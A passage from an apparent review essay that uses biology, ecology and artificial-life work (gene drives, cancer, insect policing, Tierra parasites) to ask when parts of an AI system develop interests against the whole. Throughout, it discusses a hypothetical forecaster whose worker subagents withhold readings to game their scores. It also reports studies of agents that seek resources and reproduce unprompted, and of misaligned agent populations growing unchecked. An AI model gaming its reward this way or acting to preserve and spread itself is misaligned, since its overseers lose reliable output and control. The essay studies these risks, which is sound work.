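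Price and colleagues find most of the obvious explanations weak. SR is harmful enough to favour suppression, since laboratory populations with it can run out of males and die out. A subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger driver, so the species can evolve suppressors. Bad luck seems unlikely in a fly with populations in the hundreds of thousands and many generations a year. The explanation they find most interesting is an old arms race. SR sits within reversed segments that hold more than 2,100 genes, and over a million years it may have accumulated so many defences against suppressors that no single mutation can now stop it. But they note that once the suppressors had disappeared, the defences against them should have decayed too. The question is still open because nobody has identified the genes responsible.

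It is also unclear why SR doesn't take over. Something must balance its advantage, and possible causes include repeated mating by females and lower fertility in carrier males. The long-term average in Scott and West's model depends on the rate at which new suppressors arise, which they treated as fixed. If Price and colleagues are right about the arms race, that rate can fall as a driver ages, and a selfish part may then persist for a very long time without being suppressed or destroying the whole.

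### Cancer as cheating between cells

The cells of an animal start with the same genes, so relatedness theory predicts little conflict between them until mutations arise. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation that bodies depend on. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when they are damaged or no longer needed, do specialised work, share resources, and maintain the material around them. "Cheating" here means breaking one of these rules in a way that lets the cell leave more descendants, and doesn't imply a strategy. *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) adds a sixth kind, staying close together, which breaks down when cancer cells spread to other organs.

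If cheating is a general risk of being made of cells, it should occur in every branch of life that has evolved complex bodies. Aktipis and colleagues searched the literature on seven such branches and found cancer-like growths in mushrooms, seaweeds, cacti and animals, including simple animals such as corals. In the Philippines, 39 per cent of one group of massive corals had these growths. The search found no reports of them in sponges or comb jellies, though few people have looked. Growths that spread to distant organs occur almost only in animals, probably in part because rigid walls hold plant cells in place.

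A tumour begins when a mutation lets one cell go on dividing after its neighbours have stopped. Its descendants acquire further mutations as they divide and pass them on. Cells that attract new blood vessels, or that do not respond to signals to die, leave more descendants than cells without these traits. As the tumour uses up the local oxygen and nutrients, cells that can move also gain an advantage. In some models, mobile cells face stronger selection for cheating because they can move away from the damage they cause. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that this feedback helps turn a local growth into an invasive one.

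Late in the disease, cancer cells often cooperate again, but with one another. Maley and colleagues describe clusters of tumour cells that break away and travel together, which researchers have associated with a greater ability to found new tumours. The traits a tumour evolves usually die with the patient, but different cancers evolve the same set of traits because each trait gives a cell an advantage inside any body.

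We hardly need a goal to explain an early mutant cell that has only lost a brake on division. An advanced cancer looks more like something with a goal, since it resists death, secures a blood supply and invades new tissue in ways that harm the body. But its cells don't adjust this behavior when the consequences change. During a fast, healthy cells stop dividing and protect themselves, while cancer cells often keep dividing, which makes them more vulnerable to chemotherapy that targets dividing cells. A component that planned for its own survival would also have stopped dividing.

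Bodies limit the damage partly through their layout. Tissues such as the lining of the intestine consist of small units, each with a few stem cells. A mutant cell that can't leave its unit competes with only a handful of others, so it gains little by outgrowing them. This works even if nothing detects the mutant, whereas other defences depend on detection. Damaged cells can kill themselves, and the immune system removes some of those that don't.

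### Why large animals don't get proportionately more cancer

More cells and a longer life mean more chances for a cancer to start. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live about thirty times as long, but don't get vastly more cancer, a puzzle now called Peto's paradox.

*Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* (Lynch, 2025) illustrates the scale of the paradox with a simple formula in which cancer risk is proportional to body size times the sixth power of lifespan. The sixth power reflects the five or six mutations that most adult cancers need. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, its closest living relative, and lives about three times as long, which raises the risk by another factor of about 1,000. An elephant should therefore have more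 than a million times the hyrax's risk. (Lynch's total is ten times higher, apparently because of a slipped digit.) In fact, about 4.5 per cent of each species have cancer.

The largest test in mammals found the same mismatch. *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze, Colchero and colleagues, 2021) used zoo records of 110,148 adults from 191 species, with post-mortem results for 11,840 of them. The share that died of cancer ranged from zero in 47 species to 57 per cent in the kowari, a small Australian marsupial. Body weight explained less than 1 per cent of this variation. For a given lifespan, the fitted risk fell from 3.8 per cent at one kilogram to 2.9 per cent at about a tonne, but this trend was not statistically significant.

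Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, modelled the number of tumours in each of 263 species directly, instead of first converting it to a percentage, and found that larger species do have more cancer. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that some increase is compatible with Peto's puzzle, which is that cancer rises far less with size than cell numbers predict. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several of the datasets and found that malignant tumours are more common in larger mammals but deaths from cancer are less common, both with wide margins of error. It is therefore uncertain whether cancer rises or falls with size, but everyone agrees that any increase is far smaller than predicted. Even Butler and colleagues estimate that an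 Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

Large animals seem to have reached this result in different ways. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps damaged cells kill themselves. Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, have no extra copies. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, discuss an experiment in which whale cells surprisingly needed fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous. Whales benefit instead from better DNA repair, so they accumulate fewer mutations. *From mice to humans*, a 2026 review, explains that sequencing of intestinal tissue from 16 mammal species found a similar pattern, in which long-lived species gain mutations more slowly and die with about the same total as short-lived ones. Elephants remove selfish variants quickly and whales produce fewer of them,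 but in both cases the defence became stronger as the lineage grew larger. A company that enlarges its forecaster from a thousand workers to a million gets no such improvement unless somebody builds it.

### Workers that lay eggs and nestmates that eat them

Many worker wasps, bees and ants have functional ovaries. Their unfertilised eggs can develop into males, yet in most colonies few workers lay any. They may hold back because they gain more by raising close relatives, or because they gain little from laying when other members of the colony destroy the eggs, a behaviour biologists call policing.

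The queen has a clear interest in policing because she is related to her own sons by 1/2 but to her daughters' sons by only 1/4, as *A test of worker policing theory in an advanced eusocial wasp* sets out. A worker's interest depends on how many males the queen mated with. A worker is related to a brother by 1/4, and to another worker's son by half as much as she is related to that worker. If the queen mated once, all the workers are full sisters, related by 3/4, so a worker is more closely related to a sister's son (3/8) than to a brother. If the queen mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is related to a half-sister's son by only 1/8. Workers should then prefer the queen's sons to those of other workers, though each would still do best by raising her own.

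Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, all with a single queen per colony. They examined how the share of workers that lay eggs varied with the relatedness among workers and with how effectively the colony polices them by killing their eggs. Policing clearly explained the differences better than relatedness did, and fewer workers laid where it was more effective. If restraint were voluntary, workers should lay least where they are most closely related, but the trend was the opposite. Honeybee workers, for example, are the least related of the ten species and hardly ever lay.

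Relatedness helps to explain where policing occurs. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) summarises a companion study of 90 species, in which Wenseleers and Ratnieks found policing in every species whose queens mate with several males, but in only 20 per cent of those whose queens mate once. Workers' sons were about a hundred times rarer in the first group. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), workers also destroy one another's eggs because a colony full of egg-layers gets less work done, and this can favour policing even among full sisters. The two explanations are compatible, and the 20 per cent of singly mated species that police need some explanation other than relatedness.

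Effective policing also reduces the number of workers that try to lay eggs. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) explained why. If the colony will eat most of a worker's eggs, genes that make her care for the queen's young spread more than genes that make her lay. Over many generations, suppression changes how the parts behave, so there is less to police.

A laying worker's goal partly overlaps with the colony's, because she also depends on the nest to raise her sons. The inherited tendency to lay persists at the colony's expense, but the worker isn't protecting her own existence. The workers that police the others needn't be acting for the colony's benefit. Each would gain by laying eggs of her own, and the nest stays orderly because every worker has an interest in stopping the others.

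### Cheats in mixed populations of microbes

Insects evolve too slowly for anyone to watch policing disappear, but biologists can run the equivalent experiment with microbes in months. The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells until food runs out. About 10,000 cells then gather into a small slug, which crawls to a suitable spot and forms a stalk with a ball of spores on top. A fifth of the cells build the stalk and die, and the rest become spores. A strain cheats if it contributes less than its share of the cells in the stalk.

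In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity* (2011), Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues started 24 lines from single cells. After each round they spread about a million spores from each line on a new plate, so that any mutants kept meeting unrelated or normal cells to exploit. After 30 rounds they mixed the evolved cells with the ancestor. In 18 of the 24 lines, according to co-author Joan Strassmann, the evolved cells took significantly more than their share of the spores. About a third of the evolved clones couldn't form fruiting bodies when grown alone and could survive starvation only by exploiting others. A later study, *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, found changes in the same gene in separate lines, which suggests that selection, and not just random decay, drove the loss.

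A second experiment measured how often such mutants arise. The researchers grew 90 lines for nearly a thousand generations each and repeatedly transferred one amoeba chosen at random, which removed almost all selection. None of the lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. That result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring if the mutation rate were above about one in 30,000 per generation. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* reports that the team used this limit to calculate that a colony grown from one cell could go through 100 generations or more before cheating became a problem. Even a body with a thousand times as many cells as a person's takes only about 55 doublings to grow. However, the calculation concerns cheats that spread from one generation to the next, and a tumour can kill a large animal such as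 a whale without being passed on.

Wild populations fit this picture. Among more than 2,000 wild clones, the team found none that depended entirely on cheating. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues showed in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that relatedness within wild fruiting bodies is too high for destructive cheats to spread. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes a competition among eight strains that began at equal frequencies. Different strains did well at high and at low relatedness, but their ability to cheat did not account for the difference.

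In the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cheats can drive themselves extinct. Starving cells gather by the tens of thousands, and only a small minority become spores. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, mixed cheating strains with the normal strain and put the mixtures through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats stayed common without much effect on the population, and others did so only after a crash. Some died out while the normal strain survived, and in some mixtures everything died. These cheats make few spores without help from normal cells, so they do best just before they have used those cells up.

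Cooperators can also evolve defences against cheats. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which a cheat continually exploited *Myxococcus*, and a strain evolved that suppressed the cheat, probably by producing an inhibiting substance. This defence evolved in a laboratory population without anyone designing it. The populations that died out in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment did not have time to evolve one.

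There is little reason to say that the cheats have goals. Many have simply lost an ability, and they do nothing to keep alive the cooperators they depend on. They still persist at the whole's expense for as long as it lasts. Only the third of the three questions from the electricity company's forecaster has a clear yes here, but that is enough to destroy a population.

### The wholes that are missing

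Biologists can study only organisms that still exist. Suppose half of all early multicellular lineages evolved good ways to suppress internal conflict, and that 90 per cent of these survived but only 10 per cent of the others did. Nine out of ten surviving lineages would have good suppression, although only half of the original lineages evolved it. Someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that suppression nearly always evolves when an organism needs it.

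There is some evidence of such a filter. *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher 2013) compared lineages whose groups form from one clone with lineages whose groups can include cells from different clones. Nine of the twelve clonal lineages had become permanently multicellular. None of the five others had, and their cells form groups only under certain conditions. These five survived because their cells could go on living alone. Lineages that lost that ability before they controlled their cheats would have died out, so the comparison could not include them.

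The record of gene drives has the same gap. If a driver like SR had ever spread through a whole species, the species would have run out of males and died out, so the known drivers are those that met suppressors or stalled for other reasons. Suppression can also hide how often selfish elements arise. Ågren and Clark explain that some become visible only when two populations interbreed and the offspring inherit a driver without its suppressor. Judging from surviving species alone therefore underestimates how often conflict has arisen and how hard it has been to contain.

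A new AI system hasn't passed through any such filter. It resembles a lineage at its start, and nobody yet knows which group it belongs to. Laboratory extinctions are also a poor guide to how a system with reasoning parts would fail, because parts that plan might foresee a collapse, which genes and cells can't do.

Engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can read a component's code, reset it, and forbid the exchanges that help selfish parts spread. Ågren and Clark note that selfish genetic elements generally need sex between unrelated individuals, because an element that can't reach new lineages declines along with its hosts. But a module that many companies copy into their systems doesn't have this limit. Engineers can also keep records of failures, whereas biology's failures have been lost. A company that abandons a forecaster because its workers undermined it can record how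 that happened and use the record to design the next one.

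## Ecological models of competition and their use for computing systems

Ecologists study populations that share resources without sharing a body. An alga that crowds out its rivals can go on living in the same lake, whereas a tumour dies with its patient. Ecologists have worked out when two populations can coexist and when a large community becomes unstable. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists have applied similar ideas to networks of programs with no central control, and some people expect advanced AI to develop as an ecology too.

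### Two populations and one budget

Suppose the electricity company stops fixing the number of workers and lets them copy themselves whenever they find spare computing time. There are two kinds, weather workers and traffic workers. The standard model of such competition comes from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ × (1 − (*N*₁ + *β*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂ × (1 − (*N*₂ + *β*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

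*N*₁ is the number of weather workers, *r*₁ is how fast they multiply when computing time is plentiful, and *K*₁ is how many the budget supports if there are no traffic workers. *β*₁₂ measures how much one traffic worker holds back the weather workers, compared with one extra weather worker. The symbols in the second line have the corresponding meanings for traffic workers.

Ecologists determine which populations survive by asking whether each can grow from a few members when the other is at its carrying capacity. If there are *K*₂ traffic workers and very few weather workers, the first equation gives a growth rate per weather worker of *r*₁(1 − *β*₁₂*K*₂/*K*₁). Weather workers can therefore invade if *K*₁ > *β*₁₂*K*₂, and traffic workers can invade if *K*₂ > *β*₂₁*K*₁. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives the same test in slightly different notation. The rates *r*₁ and *r*₂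 affect how fast an invasion proceeds, but not whether it succeeds.

*Synthetic Ecosystems* lists three possible outcomes: coexistence, exclusion, and a contest whose winner depends on the starting numbers. In an invented example, the budget supports 1,000 weather workers or 800 traffic workers, and *β* is the same in both directions.

| *β* | Can weather workers invade? | Can traffic workers invade? | Outcome |
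|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes (1,000 > 400) | yes (800 > 500) | 800 weather workers and 400 traffic workers |
| 0.9 | yes (1,000 > 720) | no (800 < 900) | 1,000 weather workers and no traffic workers |
| 1.5 | no (1,000 < 1,200) | no (800 < 1,500) | one kind excludes the other, depending on the starting numbers |

In the first row, the two kinds use partly different resources, so together they number more than either could alone. In the second row, exclusion can be slow. If the number of traffic workers would grow by 10 per cent a night with plenty of computing time, a small group of them among 1,000 weather workers shrinks by only 1.25 per cent a night and takes about 55 nights to halve.

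The company could test a new selfish habit the same way, by checking whether workers with the habit increase when they are rare. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* notes that a positive growth rate from rarity protects a population from extinction, at least in the short term. But the equations don't include the accuracy of the forecast, so the traffic workers would still disappear in the second row even if the forecast depended on them.

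### Niches and the paradox of the plankton

A population's niche is roughly the set of resources and conditions it needs. If two species depend on the same scarce resource and conditions stay constant, the one that can survive on less of it eventually displaces the other. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Two species can coexist if different things limit them, for example if one alga runs short of nitrogen first and the other runs short of phosphorus first.

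Plankton seem to break this rule. Many species of floating algae live in the same water and need light and the same few nutrients, so one might expect a few species to displace the rest. G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who named this the paradox of the plankton in 1961, suggested that the water changes too often for any species to finish displacing the others. For example, a species that is declining in June may be spreading again by August. Grazing animals and parasites can also keep many species alive together, if they attack whichever alga has become most common.

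In software, the rule for rewarding components largely determines the niches. If the company's script rewards every worker from one budget according to one citywide score, workers that do nearly the same job compete directly, and one lineage may replace the rest. If each district has its own budget, workers that are good at the city centre can't displace a harbour specialist. Variety among components is therefore poor evidence that they have different goals. A thousand workers could all serve the forecast perfectly and still be very diverse, because the script rewards many different jobs.

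### May's limit on random ecosystems

In the 1950s many ecologists believed that ecosystems with more species and more links between them were more stable. Robert May challenged this in 1972 with a calculation that *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) reviews.

May imagined *S* species in balance. After a small disturbance, each species would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1 if the others had no effect on it. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, which ecologists call connectance. The effects are random, helpful as often as harmful, with a typical strength (standard deviation) of *σ*. May showed that a large community of this kind almost certainly returns to balance if

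*σ*√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is above 1. The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. With a strength of 0.1, a connectance of 0.2 and 500 species, each species feels the effects of about 100 others. Their combined effect is typically 0.1 × √100, or 1, which is just enough to cancel the species' own tendency to recover. The limit is therefore 500 species. It falls to 250 if the connectance doubles, and to 125 if the strength doubles.

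The main objection to May's model is that species in real ecosystems do not interact at random, which May knew. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the model as a toy that he intended partly as a polemic. According to *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016), he concluded that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies" that keep natural systems stable.

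One such strategy is predation. More rabbits lead to more foxes, which lead to fewer rabbits, so a change in either population tends to be reversed. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011), Allesina and Tang calculated that a community made up entirely of predator-prey pairs can be much larger than a random one and still be stable. With an interaction strength of 0.5 and a connectance of 0.1, May's limit is 40 species and theirs is about 304. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) gives the general condition for stability as *σ*√(*SC*)(1 + *ρ*) < 1, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two effects in each pair. A limit of 500 species when *ρ* is 0 rises to 2,000 when *ρ* is −0.5, and falls to 222 when *ρ* is +0.5 and species tend to help or harm each other mutually.

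Thorne uses a different method that works for a particular network, not just for random ones. It separates the effects that each pair of species have on each other into an exchange, in which one gains what the other loses, and the remaining imbalance. Exchanges can be very large without causing instability. The system is guaranteed to be stable if the combined imbalances are weaker than the weakest tendency of any species to recover on its own.

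Another objection is that May assumed a balance point exists, but in a randomly wired system it might require some species to have negative populations, which is impossible. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) also argues that even random systems can become more stable as they grow, depending on how they are set up. This would fit the observation that rainforests tend to fluctuate less than the simpler communities of the Arctic.

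May's formula is still a useful warning against enlarging a network of programs without thinking about the links. If the company's 1,000 workers influenced one another at random with a strength of 0.1, each could be linked to no more than about 100 others before small errors began to grow. But the formula describes only recovery from disturbances, so a forecaster full of withholding workers can be stable while one whose workers all share the company's goal is unstable.

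### Programs that act on old information

In the 1980s, computing increasingly ran on networks without a central scheduler. In Huberman's *The Ecology of Computation*, programs move between workstations, printers and servers, much as animals move between feeding grounds. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), Huberman and Tad Hogg published the original model of such "computational ecologies" in 1988, and Kephart and colleagues found in 1989 that simulations agreed with the model's equation.

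Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out a version with two resources, which could be two servers. A fraction *f* of the programs uses server 1 and the rest use server 2. Each program reconsiders its choice at random moments, at an average rate *α*, and picks the server that seems to pay better. Its estimate of each payoff is the true value plus a random error. The fraction then changes as

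d*f*/d*t* = *α*(*P* − *f*)

where *P* is the probability that a program making a choice now prefers server 1. If information takes a time *τ* to arrive, *P* depends on how crowded the servers were at time *t* − *τ*.

In the paper's main example, a program on server 1 gets a payoff of 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*², where *f* is the fraction of programs using that server. This payoff rises until about two-thirds of the programs are there, then falls as the server gets crowded. A program on server 2 gets 7 − 3(1 − *f*), which falls as more programs join it. The two payoffs are equal, at 6.25, when 75 per cent of the programs use server 1. This split also gives the highest average payoff, and programs with instant and perfect information settle there.

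Programs overshoot when their information is delayed. Suppose their estimates are perfect but one time unit old, where a time unit is the average interval between a program's decisions. When server 1's share passes 75 per cent, programs still see the earlier, lower figure and keep moving there until the share reaches 91 per cent. By then they can see the crowding, so they leave until the share falls to 28 per cent, and the cycle repeats. The share would swing only between 68 and 77 per cent with a delay of 0.1, but between 0.5 and 99.8 per cent with a delay of 5. At those extremes the average payoff drops to about 4.0 and 5.7.

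When estimates also contain errors, the swings can become chaotic, which means they never settle into a repeating pattern and a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different history. Each program chooses sensibly given the information it has, but none of them benefits from the swings.

Larger errors can make the system more stable. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports that enough uncertainty, or enough diversity, stabilises programs of this kind however long the delay. If the errors are so large that each choice is a coin flip, half the programs use each server and the split stays steady, but the average payoff is about 5.8 instead of 6.25.

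### Rewards that create diversity

*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) describes a way to get stability with less waste. Programs choose among strategies, and a strategy becomes more common when the programs using it earn more. In Youssefmir and Huberman's version, a program that reconsiders its strategy picks each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the total payoff.

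The strategies can be very simple. In one example, 100 strategies differed only in the age of the information they used, which ranged from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99 per cent of the programs used the freshest information and the system was chaotic. After a while, the programs used a mixture of strategies, and the share using each server became steady.

Older information can help because programs using information from different times also react at different times, so their moves partly cancel out. When most programs rush to one server, those that do something else tend to earn more, and this reward makes their strategies more common. Diversity then grows until there are no more rushes to exploit.

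Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 programs and found that this calm lasted for long periods but was interrupted by sudden bursts of instability. Many mixtures of strategies can keep the system steady, but random switching slowly moves the population from one mixture to another, and sometimes to one that can't prevent swings. The swings make some strategies more profitable again, which restores the balance. When programs reconsidered their strategies more often, the system recovered faster but also became unstable more often.

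Other kinds of diversity have their own drawbacks. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares giving programs different built-in preferences with giving them different switching costs. Different preferences stabilise the system but shift it away from the best split. Different switching costs don't move the balance point, and under some conditions they gave nearly the best possible payoffs.

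Selection among components helped Hogg and Huberman's system as a whole, although nobody compared it with rival systems. In the electricity company's forecaster, selection among components led more of them to withhold readings. The results differed because the two systems assigned credit differently. In Hogg and Huberman's system, a program that avoids a crowded server earns more and also relieves the crowding. In the forecaster, a worker that withholds readings scores higher because the forecast has become more dependent on that worker.

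### Crowds of language-model agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 AI agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In all 12 groups where agents ran a small OpenAI model and could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected returned to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

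In another test, server A had recovered from a failure, but the official report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had one round left, and the researchers showed them all a record of a successful request to A. Together, the two servers could have processed eight jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed fewer than five. If the agents had chosen independently, each picking A with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

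The researchers then added a random number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. Groups of nine agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.1 jobs on average when all nine saw the same number, and 7.25 when they saw different numbers. The share of requests to A was almost the same in both cases (160 and 158 out of 216), so the different numbers helped by making members of the same group choose differently. Gemini improved in a similar way. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A whatever number it saw, so giving agents different numbers helps only if they respond to them.

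Small changes in how information is presented can matter as much. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), the same team placed agents on a circle and had them move after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when the description was a numerical summary but not when it was a histogram. In one of the two main conditions, Claude agents synchronized with the histogram but not with the summary.

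But diversity and rewards don't always help. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, groups of different models that adjusted to rewards overloaded it more often than the simplest group did. When it could serve more than that, they hardly ever overloaded it. The comparison favors the simplest group, though, because its agents just flipped a coin weighted using the resource's capacity and the number of agents, which the other groups didn't know. Seven agents are also far fewer than the thousands for which Hogg and Huberman's equations work well.

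Johnson also describes rival "tribes" that reduced overload when the resource was scarce. The experimenter's code sorted agents into these tribes and gave the tribes influence, so they are not clear evidence of subagents forming within a larger system. Johnson says it is still unknown whether agents would form such groups unaided. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports aggressive, conservative and opportunistic tribes among groups of three or four agents. A clustering program found these types in records of behaviour, and the researchers had told many of the agents to be cautious, contrarian or optimistic, so the types may be only convenient descriptions. A more useful finding is that agents often overloaded the resource more than they would have by flipping coins, apparently because they reasoned alike from the same history.

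*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models the size of a population of misaligned agents instead of its choices. If agents that work together are better at gaining members, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. If real agents behave this way, safety tests on a small group can't show that a large one is safe. Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory, and nobody has measured the critical size for real agents.

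### Where the interests come from

All these models begin with parties that already have something to gain. The Lotka-Volterra equations start with two populations and can reduce them to one, but can never produce a third. Hogg and Huberman's programs start with payoffs, and Crawley and Tanaka's agents are already trying to increase their numbers. These models can therefore help us predict what subagents will do once they exist, but we need other arguments to explain why a component acquired a goal at all.

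*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) may seem to be an exception, because its agents looked for energy in a simulated landscape and reproduced without instructions to do so. The paper interprets this as a sign of an intrinsic drive. Competition between the agents can hardly have created the tendency, because they all ran the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and had plenty of resources. The model more likely acquired it in training.

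Ecology helps explain which habits spread. In their 1988 essay *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler reserve the word "ecosystem" for cases where evolving things respond to each other as well as to fixed surroundings, so the pressures on each member also evolve. The company's forecaster is an ecosystem in this sense, because withholding readings benefits a worker only as long as neighbouring workers rely on them. But the script's random changes must first produce a worker that withholds readings.

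Programs can behave as if they were competing even when they have no separate interests. *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* (Hogg, 1995) showed that programs built to solve one shared problem can still fail to contribute enough to a common good because each has limited information, and to an outside observer they would look like free riders.

### Why an ecosystem can't be betrayed

When a lake loses half its fish species, people may regret it, but the lake hasn't failed at anything. Nobody built it for a purpose, and natural selection rarely acts between whole lakes as it does between whole organisms, whose bodies have evolved defences as a result. Miller and Drexler illustrate this difference between organisms and ecosystems by imagining a box with a window, through which someone passes in problems and rewards. A person in the box would solve many of the problems, while algae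 and fish would go on turning light into chemical energy, hardly affected by the rewards.

Competition in ecosystems can also be very wasteful. Trees grow tall mainly to avoid each other's shade, so a forest puts much of its energy into wood. If the trees all stayed short, they could store that energy as sugar or starch. An ecologist would still call the forest healthy. But if the company's workers spent most of their computing time outbidding one another, the company would say the forecaster had gone wrong. Miller and Drexler conclude that biology is a poor template for systems meant to solve problems, and they prefer markets inside software.

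This matters for predictions that advanced AI will be an ecology. *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives several reasons to expect many specialised agents instead of one unified system. Modular systems use less energy, signals take a long time to cross the solar system, and different environments call for different skills. These are good reasons to expect many parts, but they don't show that the parts would have separate interests, since a human body also has specialised parts that mostly act on local information. Whether they would depends on how people build, copy and reward them.

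The post's author asked whether humans might coexist with such agents the way many species of plankton coexist with each other. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because each plankton species survives because something lets it recover when it becomes rare. Humans would need an equivalent, such as resources the agents didn't want or rules they couldn't break.

### Ecosystem or organism as a model of one mind

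Organisms and ecosystems both contain huge numbers of competing parts, but the parts persist differently in each. This affects what the parts have to lose.

| | Ecosystem | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| How parts leave descendants | each population through its own offspring | nearly all genes through the same eggs and sperm |
| If the whole collapses | some populations survive or move elsewhere | nearly all the cells die |
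| What limits a part that spreads | shortage, rivals and predators | the same, plus defences that protect the whole |
| What selection favours in the whole | usually nothing, because wholes rarely compete | survival and reproduction |

A single neural network is more like an organism by these criteria. Training rewards the output of the whole network, and no region of the network can copy itself or move to another network. Parts of it may still compete for influence, as the box-pushing paths do in the Sokoban network.

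The electricity company's forecaster has an assigned goal, as a machine does, but the nightly script keeps and copies workers one at a time, as if they were separate populations. An ecological model may therefore predict which workers become common, while comparing the forecaster with an organism shows why that could be a problem. A collection of agents from different companies is closer to an ecosystem, because each agent can succeed while others fail and nobody has assigned the collection a goal.

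Parts that once lived independently can also come to depend on a larger whole. Miller and Drexler point to lichens, in which a fungus and an alga live so closely together that people treat them as one organism, and to mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria. Today mitochondria can't survive outside a cell, so one that badly damages its cell usually harms itself too. Designers could create a similar dependence by allowing a component to be copied only as part of the whole system.

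## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

Ecological models start with populations that already compete. Researchers using programs that copy themselves can start earlier, with one harmless program or random code, and see whether exploitation appears. The biologist Thomas Ray did this on a simulated computer called Tierra, which he introduced in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991).

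### From one program to parasites and cheats

In Tierra, memory served as space and processor time as energy. The memory held about 60,000 instructions, and programs took short turns on the processor. Once memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs, mostly those that were old or had made many errors. Tierra also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their originals. Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's code.

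Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length from them, reserved that much memory, and called a routine that copied it one instruction at a time. About 375 of its descendants soon filled the memory.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone. But when a program in Tierra didn't find a marker in its own code, the search continued into nearby memory. If a complete program was close enough, the short one ran that program's copying routine to copy itself.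 The host lost no processor time, but it now had to compete with a shorter program that could copy itself faster.

When hosts became scarce, the parasites' searches failed, and the reaper removed them for these errors. The hosts then recovered, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey. More kinds of program followed over about a billion instructions, and Ray describes the order in which they appeared in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

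| Length | How it reproduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | with its own copying routine | filled the memory |
| 45 | with a neighbour's copying routine | coexisted with the ancestor |
| 79 | with its own routine, while resisting the 45-instruction parasite | dominated for long periods |
| 51 | as a parasite that could get past this resistance | coexisted with the resistant hosts |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | with its own routine, and with the processors of parasites | drove the parasites extinct |
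| 61 | only next to another program like itself | dominated the memory |
| 27 | by capturing the processor as it passed between two of the 61-instruction programs | invaded their groups |

When a parasite ran the copying routine of the changed 80-instruction program, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor instead of handing it back. The processor then ran code that replaced the parasite's location and length with those of the 80-instruction program. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of that program.

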